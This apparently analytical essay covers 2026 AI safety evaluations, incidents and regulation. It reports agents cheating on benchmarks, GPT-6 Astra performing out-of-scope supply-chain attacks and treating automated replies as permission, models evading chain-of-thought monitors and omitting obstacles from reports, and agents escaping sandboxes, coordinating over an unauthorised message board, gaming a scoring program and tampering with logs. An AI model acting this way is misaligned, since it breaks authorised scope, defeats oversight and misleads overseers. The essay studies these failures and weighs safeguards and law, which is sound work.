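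The agents sometimes showed one of the faults they were working on. The researchers counted 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, while others had imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The rate looks low compared with METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it includes only the cheating that the researchers' monitor caught. None of the 39 were among the methods the researchers reported.

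Before the agents started, people had identified ten faults and built tests to measure each one, which was the equivalent of putting the Comet in the water tank. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a fault if nobody has a benchmark for it. They also worry that some faults appear only when a model works on its own for days. If every test takes days, nobody can try 150 methods in a weekend, so safety could improve more slowly than capability. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during long tasks of this kind.

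### Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI wrote in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but it described the later GPT-6 Astra as a clear improvement. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

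The same month, AISI's researchers published a comparison much less favourable to Astra. In a simulated security test, Astra completed supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed them in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

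These numbers depend on the test conditions, so it would be a mistake to expect the same 29.2 per cent when Astra does routine work. AISI tested Astra before its release and in a simulation, so no real software was at risk. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to see everything the model would do. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) says that these safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The researchers also started the model partway through a long job and gave it a summary of the work so far, like the ones agents rely on when a task becomes too long for them to process all at once. Such summaries had played a part in an earlier incident at AISI, so Astra was facing circumstances in which other models had already gone wrong.

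Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is better than not asking, but not much better if the model takes an automated reply as approval.

The rate of completed attacks depends on ability as well as willingness. Suppose both models had tried to attack in 40 per cent of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent. Sol would have completed an attack in 6.4 per cent of runs (0.40 × 0.16) and Astra in 29.2 per cent (0.40 × 0.73). These are almost exactly AISI's figures, although the two models in this example are equally willing to attack. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI also found a higher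 rate of unsanctioned activity in general. But developers can't just keep a model's dispositions as they are, because a model that oversteps as often as the last one and is better at it will do more harm.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right about Astra, because they tested it on different tasks. OpenAI used 54,218 tasks that were mostly everyday programming, while AISI used hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks, compared with 13 for Sol. Halving the frequency is an achievement, but OpenAI counted flags and did not measure damage. If greater skill made the average incident three times as damaging, the expected damage would still rise by half.

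There is also some reason to be cautious about the zero. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test described by Transformer, researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its safety report saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

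When METR assessed Sol, it said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less. Astra does misbehave much less, but so would a model that really was better aligned. Most of the evidence that Astra can hide things comes from tests in which researchers told it to hide them.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of several models' hacking skills. During the test, the models circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

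Some people, like LeCun, blame the incident on faulty containment. Others say the agents were pursuing a goal past the limits they had been given.

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI's containment was faulty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, finds significant gaps in how OpenAI monitored and governed its tests. The models were also running with fewer safeguards than usual. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. An ordinary security team that applied the company's own methods consistently would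 have had a good chance of stopping it.

The sandbox is harder to blame for what the agents did over the following days. OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days, and they published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In it, Greenblatt, one of the three, summarises the main results. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. A leak in the sandbox explains how the agents could reach one another and the internet, but not why they kept working on the scoring program.

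OpenAI accepts both explanations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier. Such behaviour doesn't require malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It did damage while pursuing another goal, like the warehouse system that disables its switch to ship more parcels. At least one other agent judged that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part.

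If an AI model escapes a faulty sandbox and causes harm, its developers should fix the sandbox first, since that is quicker, but they will still have a model that is prone to causing harm. AISI's researchers warn that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, so developers can't rely on these controls indefinitely.

Faulty containment explains more of the incident that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left another company's testing environment connected to the open internet, so models that had been told to attack could reach real systems. The models would bear some of the blame if they had good reason to think the systems were real and carried on anyway.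 Investigators would need evidence of this to show that the models were pursuing a goal past its limits.

An incident at AISI that summer separates the two explanations better, because it did not involve a sandbox that could have failed. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs altogether. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Some agents then attacked real targets. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI, found this "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. He notes that most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the tests did not reflect ordinary use.

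Unclear instructions may have contributed. OpenAI points out that the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI agrees that this may have been a cause. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's own explanation is that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective.

AISI's later study of Astra partly tested whether clearer instructions would solve the problem. It rewrote the task to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere on the internet. Better instructions are therefore worth writing, but they don't remove the behaviour, and neither a leak nor a vague prompt can explain those attacks. The attacks also fit the broader pattern AISI reported in a separate study of its cyber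 tests, where every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it and the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This can be seen as engineering working as it should. OpenAI tested its product, found a fault and gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. Pinker said makers do this, and Jensen Huang recommended it when he advised companies not to release unsafe products. An engineer does her job in the same way when she finds during a load test that a bridge sags too far and keeps it closed.

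It could also be a sign that OpenAI could not predict what its training would produce. Weeks earlier, the company had described GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment. The next version had a fault in the same area, which OpenAI found only by testing the model after training it. This is like discovering in a load test that a bridge sags, when no calculation had predicted it. A developer in this position has to rely on its tests to catch every serious fault, and hope that the model does no harm before or during them.

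OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its safety record did not improve to match. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz thinks developers are losing ground if scores only stay level, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

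| OpenAI model | OpenAI's own alignment findings | Unrequested attacks completed in AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Went beyond users' intent more than GPT-5.5 | 6.3% (GPT-5.5: none) |
| GPT-6 Astra | About half as many serious flags as Sol | 29.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its scope; not released | No figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests | No figure |

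Mowshowitz's argument depends on how much evidence a passed test provides. Suppose engineers have tried to correct a fault in a model and think there is an even chance that they succeeded. A corrected model would pass their test 95 per cent of the time. If an uncorrected model can't recognise the test, it passes only 10 per cent of the time, so a pass should raise the engineers' confidence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent. If an uncorrected model often recognises the test and passes 60 per cent of the time, a pass should raise their confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 per cent.

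Testers can recover some of the difference by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a way to build scenarios that none of the models in the study could reliably distinguish from real use. The study is from April, before Astra, so testers would have to check whether newer models can distinguish them.

Meanwhile, the models have become much better at attacking computer networks. On 1 December, AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run they completed. However, AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, some of its usual protections were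 off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models were also doing what AISI had asked, so the result is evidence of capability, not overstepping. GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished in 15.4 hours for $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the newer model is only as well aligned as the older one, it can do the same damage in about a third of the time.

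## Does AI safety need its own field and its own rules?

OpenAI's own staff found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and its managers decided not to release the model. Unlike a new airliner, the model did not need approval from an outside authority. The episode fits the institutional claim that AI safety needs no separate field, since the developer caught its own mistake. But bridge designers also work under codes and licences, so people who compare AI safety to bridge building should be willing to ask what outside rules AI developers ought to face.

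### Airliners bred from birds

In his July 2024 talk, Russell told safety researchers that the phrase "making AI safe" was "a conceptual trap" because it suggests that somebody else delivers AI systems and safety researchers then have to make them harmless. He compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and people having to make its contents safe. He wanted researchers to ask how to build safe AI in the first place. He also said that the whole field of AI, not just AI safety, had to become much more like aviation and nuclear power. He thought it was then closer to "avant-garde cookery theater".

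AI companies often object that they can't make confident statements about the safety of their systems, so a law that demanded such statements would hand the lead to China. Russell replied with an invented history of aviation. In it, soon after the Wright brothers flew, breeders overtook them with larger and larger birds, until the birds had 200-foot wingspans and could carry passengers. The breeders asked the aviation regulator for a certificate. Officials told them to come back with proof of safety, because in all the tests the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders instead lobbied Congress to abolish the rules.

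Russell argues that the companies chose a technology nobody can vouch for, and that this is their problem, not the human race's. That seems fair, but regulators in the story lose little by turning the birds away because aeroplanes exist. Russell's own alternatives are less advanced. He reported that a machine built to be uncertain about people's wishes could now help a player make things in the video game Minecraft, and admitted that nobody could yet tell the public to replace ChatGPT with one. A closer comparison would be a regulator in 1903 choosing between dangerous birds and an aeroplane that flies a few hundred yards. Refusing the birds might still be right, but people would have to wait a while for airliners.

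Russell also said that developers who did their job properly would not have to test their systems at all. But makers of jet engines fire dead birds into a running engine before regulators certify it, however good their calculations are.

He ended the talk by asking for an international association for AI safety, a global-scale research institute, and companies devoted to provably safe AI. Asking for separate safety organisations seems odd for someone who wants safety to be part of AI. The most likely explanation is that he wants the two fields to become one but doesn't expect the existing companies to make that happen.

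### Work that no customer asks for

Some safety research would probably never happen if it depended on product teams, because they fix the faults that customers notice. In 2015, Soares and colleagues were already looking for ways to build a system that wouldn't resist being shut down, although no customer owned one that could. Nick Bostrom, who named instrumental convergence, worked as a philosopher at Oxford rather than on a product team. Even the automated repairs of 2026 began with ten faults that people had already identified and learned to measure.

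In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the boundary of a field influences who works together, which research people take seriously and which experts governments consult. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition includes work on bias and privacy, which many safety researchers treat as marginal because they worry mainly about future catastrophes.

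Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is just a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and recommend ways to reduce them. If those methods defined the field, it would exclude the theory of instrumental convergence, research on whose values a system should follow, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. The makers of the routing system that sent vans past a school, for example, could have used hazard analysis to identify the danger to the children, but not to decide whether the courier company or the parents should have the final say over the route.

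Their definition is broad, and a company could exploit it by describing almost any improvement as an attempt to reduce harm. It also doesn't settle where the researchers should work, since a product team can carry out a project that aims to reduce harm. If they work in a separate department, other engineers may come to treat safety as somebody else's job, which is the attitude Russell was complaining about.

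### The discipline that already existed

Some critics accept that safety needs specialists but complain that AI safety researchers have ignored the existing ones. A 2023 blog post, *AI Risk and Engineering Practice*, asks why people who worry about AI make so little use of the large literature on failures in reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. One of Byrnes's readers recommended the advice of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of the discipline of system safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes her definition of system safety as "the management of hazards", which covers finding, evaluating, eliminating and controlling them.

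Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied Leveson's work to AI. In his view, safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the institutions that govern it, so developers can't achieve safety by improving the model alone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) begins with Leveson's lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Even if its makers adjust the predictions to meet a mathematical standard of fairness, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will keep making more arrests there, and the arrest records will bias the next version of the software.

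Dobbe also discusses the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while Autopilot was on. Tesla said that neither Brown nor Autopilot had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The official investigators found human error, but they also blamed a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The car's control system could not identify a lorry in that position. Its makers could have improved the vision system or prevented Autopilot from running on roads where lorries cross.

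Under Leveson's method, whoever controls a process safely must have a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate model of the process. Dobbe finds that Dutch officials lacked most of these when they used software to classify families by their risk of fraud. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families in what became known as the childcare benefits scandal, and some lost their homes. The software relied on illegitimate data and did not account for the harm a false accusation does to a family, and nothing in the system protected people from its mistakes.

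The same questions are useful for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test, but they missed warning signs, and agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages. The company has since adopted a rule that Leveson would recognise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. Engineers can enforce this rule without knowing why an agent tries to get out.

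The online textbook AI Safety Book places its subject within safety engineering and cites Leveson, so the complaint that AI safety researchers ignore this discipline is partly out of date. Her approach also leaves much for AI specialists to do. Dobbe says that building safety limits into a trained model is notoriously hard, so he recommends expecting the model to fail and putting safeguards around it. That is sensible, but a model that searches for gaps in the safeguards is an unusual component, and someone has to study how it searches.

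### OpenAI's safety teams

In October 2023, OpenAI said it divided its safety work among a Safety Systems team for the models it was about to release, a Superalignment team for future systems more intelligent than people, and a new Preparedness team to measure dangerous capabilities. It had promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI said it would integrate the group's work more deeply into the rest of its research. Leike, whose warning provoked LeCun's remark about airliners in 1925, said his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. The mission alignment team that Achiam led was also disbanded in 2026.

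Moving researchers into other teams makes their work harder to check, though it doesn't prove that a company has abandoned the work and could even be what Russell wanted. Outsiders can ask whether a separate team received the fifth of the computing power it was promised. When safety research is part of everyone's job, there is no such promise to check, and managers can gradually reduce the effort without announcing it.

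After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave safety staff a larger part in training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors now watch training runs and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a possible problem. OpenAI expects staff to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In July the agents took about four hours to find a way to cheat on the whole test, so alerts this fast might have made a difference. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and a product team might have been reluctant to pay that without an accident to justify it.

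OpenAI's September guidelines for training also call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In November, OpenAI added safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. This resembles bridge building, where the designer does the calculations and another engineer checks them. But all three people who approve a training run work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff.

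### Permission before use

A builder has to show that a bridge is safe before it opens, and Russell wants AI developers to face a similar burden of proof. He concedes that "safe" is too vague a requirement for a law, because its meaning depends on culture and context. He instead proposes that developers show their systems will not cross certain "red lines", meaning plainly unacceptable behaviour. His examples include a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He would back up the proof with an off switch and a detector that nobody can remove.

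Several of the most capable models of 2026 broke into other computers, so their developers could not have met this standard. People may see this as an argument for the rule or as a sign that it would stop the industry, depending on how much they want these models. The red line about break-ins is also a little unclear, because security testers break into computers with permission, and Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission.

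Russell would have computers enforce the rule against developers who don't care about the law. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer refuses to run it until it has checked the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but someone must still find it, and nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never help a terrorist.

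The timing of approval also matters. A regulator who inspected only finished products would have been too late to help Hugging Face, which was attacked during a test. Failures can also appear after testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company released only to some of its own staff. The model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. The company concluded that it should introduce models gradually. A regulator could likewise grant permission in stages, first for training, then for limited use and later for release.

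OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something like this. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, though they leave open who would enforce it. As a basis for the levels they suggest perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the average loss for each fragment of a word, using natural logarithms, then

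perplexity = e^L

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose between five equally likely fragments.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, partly because companies divide words differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage and each has a total loss of 2,000. The first company's software splits the passage into 1,000 fragments, so the average loss is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. The second company's splits it into 1,250 fragments, so the average loss is 1.6 and the perplexity is about 5.0. A regulator who set the perplexity limit at 6 would require safeguards from only one of the companies. Bridge inspectors have an easier job because a tonne is the same in every design office. Counting the loss per character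 of text would solve the problem of different fragments, but perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI publishes, because its internal code produces them.

### The argument for safety

In some dangerous industries, regulators ask operators for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits new technology because operators can choose their own methods, provided they can defend them.

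*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests how developers could write a safety case. They could argue that a fairly weak model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, they would have to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. OpenAI can no longer rely on the first, easier argument about Astra's hacking ability, because it decided in August that the model might have reached the company's critical level.

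Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments and says a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Unlike Russell, it thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It aims for an argument that other people can check, ideally one that ends with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

A long argument can look stronger than it is. Suppose a safety case depends on twelve claims, such as that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that the monitors would notice an attempted break-in. If reviewers are 97 per cent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that all twelve are true is

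0.97^12 ≈ 0.69

So there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one is false. The model might still be harmless in that case, but the argument would not have shown it. Developers can do better with safeguards that back one another up, so that the conclusion still holds if one fails.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reward-based stage of training, built around alignment, containment and monitoring. They include keeping unalterable records of what agents did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.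 These are probably early versions, since the difficulties are unlikely to have disappeared in that time.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the safety professions, find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed. Older industries have learned that an official safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the lawyer who led the review found that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company that has already planned a release date may be tempted to make the same assumption.

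### Auditors in Illinois

An outside auditor can make this harder. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and hire independent auditors to check that it complies.

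This kind of audit is weaker than a bridge inspection, because the auditors check whether the company did what it promised in a framework that it wrote itself. A company that promised little could pass easily. Still, outside audits would make it harder for developers to drop a promise quietly.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens "outside a controlled test". Lawyers could dispute whether a test is still controlled once the agents have escaped from it.

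Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of startups, calling the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Very few startups have revenue of $500 million, which greatly weakens his objection. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, by contrast, says in the same article that audits should be a foundation for accountability and not its upper limit. He points out that even the developers seem unable to predict or control their systems reliably.

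The penalties support his argument. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* gives the maximum as $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, since it gives private citizens no new right to sue.

### When is a chatbot defective?

People harmed by an AI system can sometimes sue under older laws on defective products. In many of these cases the maker is strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took care, but the person suing must still show that the product was defective. Courts therefore have to decide something close to the definitional claim that a harmful system is badly engineered.

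The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A model released in November 2026 would generally still come under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

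Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts should consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it keeps learning after release. This standard is closer to the definitional claim than to a buyer's contract, because it doesn't depend on what the buyer ordered, and bystanders can also seek compensation. The parents on the school street could argue that the routing system was defective even though it met all four of the courier company's measures.

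But a product can hurt someone without being defective. People expect a kitchen knife to cut, so its maker is not liable just because it cuts someone. The directive also lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence could be strongest for AI models that engineers understand poorly. Partly to offset such problems, the directive allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, psychological harm and damage to private property or data, so a company like Hugging Face would have to seek compensation under a different law.

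American states have their own rules. Many courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Suppose the thirty vans each carried 100 parcels on 80 winter mornings. Avoiding the school at eleven pence a parcel would have cost

30 × 100 × 80 × £0.11 = £26,400

Serious injuries to two children cost far more than that, so the route looks defective by this test. A court would then have to divide the blame between the supplier and the courier company that refused the safer route.

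The test is harder to apply if no better design exists. A court that compared Russell's passenger birds only with other passenger birds might find nothing wrong with any of them. Safety research can therefore change what the law requires. When AI agents cheaply reduced sycophancy in small models, they produced the kind of evidence a lawyer could use to argue that a safer chatbot was available.

Lawyers are already making arguments of this kind. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes twelve lawsuits that a California court grouped in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability traditionally covers products but not services. If the courts agree with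 OpenAI, the product liability claims could fail before a court considers whether the design was bad.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the best-known ruling on this question, allowing product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies after the death of a 14-year-old user. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question of whether a chatbot is a product remained open. The ruling came early in the case, and the judge accepted that the app was a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties settled before a court decided whether the design was defective.

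Courts have similarly distinguished design from content in cases about social media. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a young user regardless of the content she saw. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* warns that appeal courts may disagree, and that chatbots may not fit the pattern. Chatbots are certainly an awkward fit, because a sycophantic chatbot does its harm through the words it writes, whereas an endless feed is separate from the posts in it.

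State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, claiming among other things that the company is strictly liable for ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). In September its attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its guardrails. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states sued in October. In Congress, some senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

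Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent accidents if the company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. If it considered only its own money, it would not spend $1 billion to remove the risk. Requiring approval in advance, or enough insurance to cover the damage, would deal with this better than a lawsuit afterwards.

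### Rules before standards

The lack of standards was a better argument against the Illinois audits than their cost. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certificates. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His reply addresses staffing, but auditors also need standards to measure against.

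OpenAI accepts that this is a gap. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In another September post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says that standards could provide shared definitions of good evidence and agreed minimum safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The comparison with bridges gives reason for caution about this plan, because the bridge code comes from highway officials, who buy bridges, whereas the companies behind the new body sell the models it would judge.

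Some rules need fewer standards than others. A law that limited how often a model may break into other computers would need a reliable way to measure the rate, and nobody has one that works for models that can tell when they are being tested. A duty to report incidents needs only a definition of an incident, and courts were deciding cases about dangerous products long before most industries had written standards. Lawmakers could start with these rules and use the reports to write stricter ones. The people who set the target for American bridges could learn from a sample of bridges, but Illinois will not begin collecting reports of AI incidents until 2028.
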